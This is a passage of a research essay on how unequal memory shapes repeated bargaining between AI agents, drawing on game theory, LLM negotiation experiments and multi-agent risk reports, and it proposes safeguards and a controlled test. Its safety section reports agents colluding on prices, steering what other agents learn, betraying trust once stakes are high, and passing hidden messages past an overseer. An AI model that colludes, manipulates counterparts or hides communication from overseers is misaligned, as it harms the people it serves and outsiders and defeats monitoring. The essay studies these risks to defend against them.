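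Some reputations need much less memory. Pei (2022), in *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, considers a seller who can make an effort or shirk, and customers who see only how often it made an effort in the last *K* rounds. He proves that a patient seller can secure its commitment payoff even if *K* is 1. In his model, effort costs the seller less when customers trust it, so a seller willing to make an effort to regain trust would have gained even more by making that effort while it was still trusted. No seller therefore has a reason to shirk and later rebuild its reputation, and customers can safely trust a clean record, however short.

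A longer record can even hurt the customers. Suppose a customer gains 1 by trusting a seller who makes an effort and loses 0.7 by trusting one who shirks. A customer who doesn't trust the seller gets 0.7 if the seller makes an effort and nothing if the seller shirks. The customer should then trust any seller whose chance of shirking is below 30 percent.

Now suppose customers see ten rounds and the seller shirks in every tenth round. Each customer sees nine efforts and one lapse, can't tell when the lapse happened, and puts the chance of a lapse in the current round at about 10 percent. So customers keep trusting the seller, and they average 0.83 a round instead of 1. Pei shows that if the record is short enough, the seller makes an effort in almost every round.

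This result doesn't directly cover toughness in bargaining. Pei assumes that the action that builds the reputation always lowers the seller's payoff in the current round, but a high price earns the seller more whenever the buyer accepts it. A tough bargainer may still need opponents with longer memories. It would be unlikely to intimidate a language-model agent that sees only the last two deals.

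### Agents of unequal ability

Most experiments on bargaining between AI agents vary the models' capability rather than their memory. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models bargaining over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. Every model played both buyer and seller against every other model and itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget, which the researchers set at five levels. Each negotiation was independent of the others and lasted at most 30 rounds.

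To measure the effect of unequal ability, Zhu and colleagues compared the 39 negotiations that seven pairs of models had all completed successfully. Their strong model was DeepSeek-R1. These are five of the seven pairs:

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail price | Average payment compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
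| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |

Having a weak model cost sellers much more than it cost buyers. The percentages in the last column also understate the sellers' losses, because a seller pays the wholesale cost out of the price it receives, so its profit falls by a larger percentage than its price.

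Many buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, although the prompt told them not to unless necessary. Sellers then aimed for that figure, and buyers with large budgets sometimes paid more than the retail price. A seller that stored the buyer's budget could use it in every later deal, although this experiment had no later deals.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with $100 to spend, in a week-long office marketplace. The company ran four versions in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees exchanged goods according to one all-Opus version, in which agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

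Across the 161 items that sold in at least two runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. Yet participants rated the deals equally fair whichever model represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results.

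Some participants told their agents to bargain aggressively. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set higher asking prices, and the difference was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for this. Aggressive buyers didn't pay significantly less.

Instructions mattered more in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which reports on a large international competition. Entrants wrote prompts for negotiating agents and refined them over several attempts. Warmth, dominance and planning all affected how well the agents did. The two results are compatible, because a prompt that has been tested and improved is very different from a style that a colleague requests in a ten-minute interview.

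Even capable agents can bargain slowly when they have private information. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares agents in a simulated supply chain with ideal rational bargainers. The agents agreed in 98 to 99 percent of negotiations, but took about three rounds on average, compared with one or one and a half for rational bargainers. They achieved about 95 percent of the possible gains before counting the cost of delay, and about 66 percent after. The delays could come from agents refusing early offers to hide their limits, or simply from a habit of haggling. The study compares model tiers, the order of offers, buyer types and levels of patience, so it doesn't show how a record of earlier deals would affect bargaining.

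### Do agents use their records?

In two experiments from 2026, agents bargained repeatedly and could draw on earlier deals. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash play 20 negotiations in a row, one as a buyer with a private budget and the other as a seller with a private cost. Both could see all earlier negotiations. Under most of the 49 prompt combinations they tried, an agent did about as well in the last five negotiations as in the first five.

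The agents may still have learned something. If the buyer and the seller both got better at reading each other, their improvements could have cancelled out. The agents did improve when Liu, Wang and colleagues gave them a way to use the record. A second model studies the past negotiations and imitates the opponent. The agent then comes up with several strategies, tests each one against the imitation, and uses whichever does best. Since the record itself was the same, the improvement came from extra computation and a better model of the opponent.

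In the larger test, *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), 18 models each ran online stores for one simulated year, in five separate runs. The agents bought stock from suppliers whose costs they couldn't see. Fixed rules determined the suppliers' prices and concessions, and a language model only put them into words. When an agent's context reached 120,000 tokens, the software dropped the oldest material, but the agent could keep up to 20 notes, for example on the prices suppliers had accepted.

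A record of past negotiations should be useful here, because the supplier has a hidden limit and follows fixed rules. The agents returned 8,647 times to an honest supplier for an item they had already bought there, yet 16 of the 18 models did not clearly get lower prices as the year went on. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, which comes from the same company as the benchmark, improved the most. Some of the others may have had little room to improve because they had already bargained well on the first order. All 18 models had the same memory system, so the benchmark compares how well they use memory and can't show how much worse they would have done without it.

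A direct test would use the same model on both sides and give only the seller a record of earlier deals. Only half of the buyers would know about the record. If the theory is right, the record should raise the seller's income from buyers who don't know about it, and could lower its income from buyers who know about it and plan ahead. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation in which customers' agents search for businesses' agents, question them and make deals, would suit this test. It was built to measure how well such markets serve people and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation, and other researchers can extend it.

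## Consequences for the safety of systems with many agents

When an agent does badly in repeated dealings, the loss falls on the person or company it acts for, and sometimes on outsiders. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and lists unequal information among the causes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Australian government commissioned, adds that this inequality can grow over repeated dealings. Neither report separates memory from other advantages. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists multi-agent stability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, but describes multi-agent systems as an area of ongoing research.

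### How unequal memory could do harm

Anyone who deals with an agent that keeps learning can influence what it learns. A supplier might refuse every offer below 70 for a month, at some cost to itself, until the buyer's agent treats 70 as the lowest price worth offering. In the ShapeLLM experiments, one language model steered another in this way, though the experiments used only a small model whose weights changed between matches.

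Many deployed agents have fixed weights, but their behaviour can still change as they accumulate notes from session to session. *Zombie Agents* (2026) defines an agent's state as its weights together with its external memory. The ShapeLLM experiments did not test whether an agent can be steered through its notes. If it can, the influence may be hard to undo. According to *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recognising and blocking a harmful influence in one place rarely establishes that it can't become active again elsewhere.

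Agents with a shared record can also coordinate against one that lacks it, as in the theorems where two players use their common memory to punish a third. The best field evidence of coordination comes from much simpler software. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues report that adoption raised margins by 28 percent where two stations competed. Reid and colleagues, who also cite research by Assad and colleagues, put the rise at roughly 36 percent in markets with two or three stations. The algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. This is strong evidence that software can learn to keep prices high, but nobody varied what the stations or their customers could remember.

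Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment that bears more directly on shared records, in which one language model tried to pass a secret to another in text that would look innocent to an equally capable overseer. GPT-4 did this undetected 26 percent of the time. Success rates rose significantly when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. A long history of private dealings would give two agents such knowledge.

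Long records may also lock agents into retaliation, as they seemed to do in some of the open models that Liu and colleagues tested, though other models kept cooperating. Hammond and colleagues describe a related problem in simulations where language models shared a limited resource, such as the fish in a lake. Even the most advanced models prevented its collapse only 54 percent of the time. In earlier work with other learning agents, when one agent took too much, others often responded by taking more themselves. These studies show how aggression spreads, but they did not test whether shorter records would stop it.

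The remaining harm is that people can lose out without noticing. In Project Deal, Anthropic's office marketplace, a Claude Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Claude Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated deals by the two models as almost equally fair, with averages of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. They gave these ratings after seeing their results from all four versions of the market, whereas a real customer would see only one.

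Project Deal varied model quality, so it is only indirect evidence about memory. But a difference in memory between agents could be just as hard to notice. If a supplier uses its records to raise its price gradually towards a buyer's limit, the buyer's owner still sees a purchase below the limit every week and has no sign that a supplier without records would have charged less.

### Fixing the agent's policy

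Other agents can't teach new behavior to an agent that follows the same rule throughout their interaction. If the rule uses only the last few rounds and the other agent knows the rule, keeping a longer record doesn't help that agent either. To get this protection, the developer has to freeze the agent's notes and stored files as well as its weights.

However, a fixed agent can't repair its own flaws. Reid and colleagues use the term *policy exploitation* for cases where an agent finds a flaw in its counterpart and builds a strategy around it. Tit-for-two-tats, for example, earns 1.5 a round against an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting, until someone changes its rule. If a company runs a thousand copies of the same agent, all of them have the same flaw. Hammond and colleagues expect agents that adapt while deployed to have a competitive advantage, which will make many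 developers reluctant to freeze their agents.

A developer could instead let the agent learn at intervals. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators might need to limit the size and frequency of learning updates in the most important systems. Less frequent updates are not enough on their own, because ShapeLLM's learner updated only between matches and still ended up with 0.10 a round.

Learning from many counterparts at once should help more. If 500 counterparts contribute equally to an update, each supplies 0.2 percent of the evidence. But if one of them opens 100 accounts, it supplies about 17 percent. This defence therefore requires making it hard for one counterpart to open many accounts.

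### Limiting or summarising the record

A shorter record lets agents forget old conflicts. It can also make an agent more trustworthy, because an AI system could commit to erasing private information that others reveal to it, as Hammond and colleagues point out. People and organisations can't reliably forget on purpose. In the ten-round sale to a buyer who looks ahead, deleting the record would raise the seller's income, provided the buyer could verify the deletion.

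Reid and colleagues recommend keeping a separate working context for each counterpart, mainly to stop confidential data from leaking between them. This would also stop a seller's agent from taking what one customer revealed and using it to negotiate with that customer's business partner. It would not help with a ratchet effect or a feud within a single relationship.

Forgetting also makes an agent easier to cheat repeatedly. Suppose a supplier delivers every fifth order late, and the buyer's agent sees only the last three orders. Just before each late delivery, the agent sees three on-time deliveries.

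A summary could keep such facts without the whole history, but the agent also has to know how to use it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), agents negotiated repeatedly in groups that could include a covert adversary, and carried trust scores from one game to the next. Accurate scores did not significantly improve outcomes unless agents also received guidance on how to use them.

### Giving both sides the same log

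A shared log gives both sides the same record to look up and helps settle disputes. Reid and colleagues propose logs that reveal tampering, in which each participant cryptographically signs the record of what its own agents did. They note that a signature proves only that the participant vouched for the record, not that the recorded action took place.

Agents with equal records can still get unequal results, because one may read them better, as the gains from MemoPilot's trained notes suggest. Giving every agent a long record can also be bad for everyone. In the public goods game, GPT-OSS-20B agents earned less when all three had long histories than when all had short ones. A developer who shares a log therefore still has to decide how much of it the agents should see.

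It is also difficult to decide who should have access to records of agents' behaviour. Hammond and colleagues warn that the monitoring needed for reputation systems raises privacy concerns, and suggest cryptographic methods that could verify behaviour while revealing less. A log that every seller in a market can read would also give sellers the shared record they need to collude against buyers.

Even an accurate log of past behavior can mislead. Reid and colleagues describe *last-mile betrayal*, in which an agent builds trust and then defects when the stakes are highest. For example, a seller might honestly fill 50 small orders, earning $20 on each, then keep a $5,000 prepayment and disappear. Limiting the size of a single deal protects the buyer better here than keeping a longer log would.

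### Randomising where predictability is costly

Suppose a buyer can afford to inspect one delivery in five. A supplier saves $10 by sending substandard goods and loses $60 if the buyer catches it. If the buyer inspects every fifth delivery, a supplier that remembers the last few inspections can cheat on the other four and gain $40. If the buyer instead inspects each delivery with 20 percent probability, cheating gains $10 four times out of five and loses $60 otherwise, for an average loss of $4 per delivery. Remembering past inspections then doesn't help the supplier, as long as the buyer uses a proper random number generator.

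Reid and colleagues apply similar reasoning to automatic limits on the use of shared resources. They recommend hiding the exact conditions that trigger these limits, so that agents can't game them.

Randomising in the wrong situation hurts an agent's performance. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found cases where GPT-4o recognised that one action was best whatever the others did, but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". It did worst of the six models they tested. Unpredictability also makes it harder for an agent to get its counterpart to understand and rely on a commitment.

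### Refusing lopsided terms by a known rule

An agent can make greed unprofitable by refusing unequal offers often enough. Unbending strategies do this to extortioners in the prisoner's dilemma. For a simple bargaining version, suppose a proposer offers the agent a share of 100 points and both get nothing if the agent refuses:

| Offer to the agent | Chance that the agent accepts | Proposer's average | Agent's average |
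|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 80% | 48 | 32 |
| 30 | 65% | 45.5 | 19.5 |
| 20 | 55% | 44 | 11 |

A proposer who knows the rule earns the most by offering an equal split. Refusing everything below 50 would create the same incentive, but it would lose more deals when the proposer made an honest mistake. The agent needs no memory to follow the rule. If the proposer doesn't know the rule, its long memory even helps the agent, because the proposer can learn sooner from past refusals that low offers earn less.

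The rule works only if the agent knows how much there is to divide. If the true total is 60 but the agent believes it is 100, an offer of 30 is an equal split but looks greedy, and the agent refuses it 35 percent of the time. In real bargaining, the other side often has a reason to misstate the total.

Hammond and colleagues also warn that the ability to make credible commitments can serve good or bad ends. An agent that can bind itself to refuse unfair terms can also bind itself to carry out a threat. They suggest restricting the kinds of commitment agents may make, and developing agents that can renegotiate fairly when circumstances change. The evidence for unbending strategies comes from calculations and simulated populations, which may not predict how language-model agents would respond.

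### Third-party enforcement

Tewolde and colleagues provide the best comparison so far of ways to sustain cooperation between language-model agents. Their six models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and they told each agent to maximise its own points. They used the same four types of game as Liu and colleagues, and added one of these mechanisms at a time:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80 percent after each round, and see the last three rounds.
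- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round and see their new partner's last three rounds. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's earlier partners, and so on.
- **Mediation.** Players can delegate their move to a mediator, whose published plan depends on who else delegates.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments to one another that depend on what each of them does.

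For mediation and contracts, the agents proposed the terms themselves and voted on them. In the table, 0 percent is what players earn on average if everyone defects, and 100 percent is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
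| Reputation | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

The two most successful mechanisms don't use a record of past play. The players meet once, and the mediator or the contract makes one player's result depend on what the others do. An agent with a longer memory would therefore be unable to use it during the game, though past dealings could still help it propose terms in its favour.

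The fuller reputation record did worse in all four games, with nearly two-thirds of the average gap coming from the trust game. Strangely, the agents also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. In further tests on the prisoner's dilemma, reputation worked best when agents saw two rounds instead of three or four. Under repetition, the number of rounds they saw hardly mattered. These records are all short, so the results don't show what a record of 80 rounds would do.

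Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more. The average rose to 99 percent with repetition and to 100 percent with either mediation or contracts, but fell to 2 percent with no mechanism. They could not run this test for reputation, but under the other three mechanisms, competition between models favoured cooperation over exploitation.

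Agents can split payoffs unequally even when the average payoff is high. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets if nobody contributes. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 points each player gets from full cooperation. Both figures varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. This problem mostly disappeared in their simulated population once the models that occasionally defected became rarer.

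These games enforced contracts automatically and at no cost. Outside the laboratory, somebody has to establish what happened and make the losing side pay. Reid and colleagues suggest agreements that software enforces automatically, named arbitrators, and cooling-off periods before large transactions become final. They acknowledge that people can contest or reverse a bad deal only at human speed, which may be too slow if an agent makes hundreds of deals an hour.

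Existing law covers some of these dealings. The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, has published guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), a business is as responsible for its AI agent as for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. A consumer can therefore pursue the business over a loss, but has to notice the loss first.

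Enforcement can also protect harmful agreements. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents can amount to collusion against everyone else. An enforcer must therefore be able to reject a contract that harms outsiders, just as courts refuse to enforce price-fixing agreements.

### A test that would isolate memory

In most existing experiments, the agents differ in other ways besides memory, such as the shaper's training in ShapeLLM. Liu and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of memory by pairing short-history agents with long-history ones, but they did not let either agent learn between matches.

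*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) compares negotiations in which neither agent, only the buyer, only the seller, or both agents have information about the other side's priorities, with 100 negotiations in each condition. A test of memory could use the same design, varying which agents have records of earlier interactions.

Let two copies of one model, A and B, play series of ten 50-round matches, with the same instructions and with roles that swap between series. B always sees only the last two rounds of the current match. In half of the series, B is *fixed* and keeps nothing else. In the other half, B is a *learner* and rewrites a short file of notes after each match. A receives one of four records:

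- the last two rounds
- the whole current match
- the whole current match and all earlier ones against B
- a record as long as the previous one, but from matches against a different opponent

The last record is a control. If it raises A's payoff as much as the true record does, A probably gains because a long history makes it more aggressive, not because it has learned anything about B.

| Kind of leverage | How to measure it |
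|---|---|
| Relative advantage | A's average payoff minus B's when A has the longer record |
| Absolute advantage | A's payoff with the longer record minus its payoff with two rounds, against the same kind of B |
| Control | How far A can move B's payoff towards a high or low target that the researchers pick at random |

The measurement of control needs separate series, because an agent that aims at a target for B is no longer maximising its own payoff.

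With a fixed B, the researchers can also calculate the best payoff A could have got. In the prisoner's dilemma, two rounds have 16 possible histories. If B doesn't see the round number, asking it for its move 1,000 times after each history measures its probability of cooperating in each case to within about three percentage points. The best response needs only two rounds of recall, so a longer record can help A only to discover B's rule. Any remaining gap between A's payoff and the best possible one shows how badly A uses the information it has.

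A hundred series per condition would probably be enough to detect a large effect. If average payoffs vary between series with a standard deviation of half a point, a hundred series per condition would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points a round. Detecting a difference of 0.1 points with the same probability would take about 400 series per condition.

The results would help developers choose between the safeguards. If A's longer record raised its payoff only against a learning B, developers would have good reason to freeze an agent's notes during its dealings. If the record put A ahead of B without raising A's payoff, shortening the record would protect B without lowering A's payoff.
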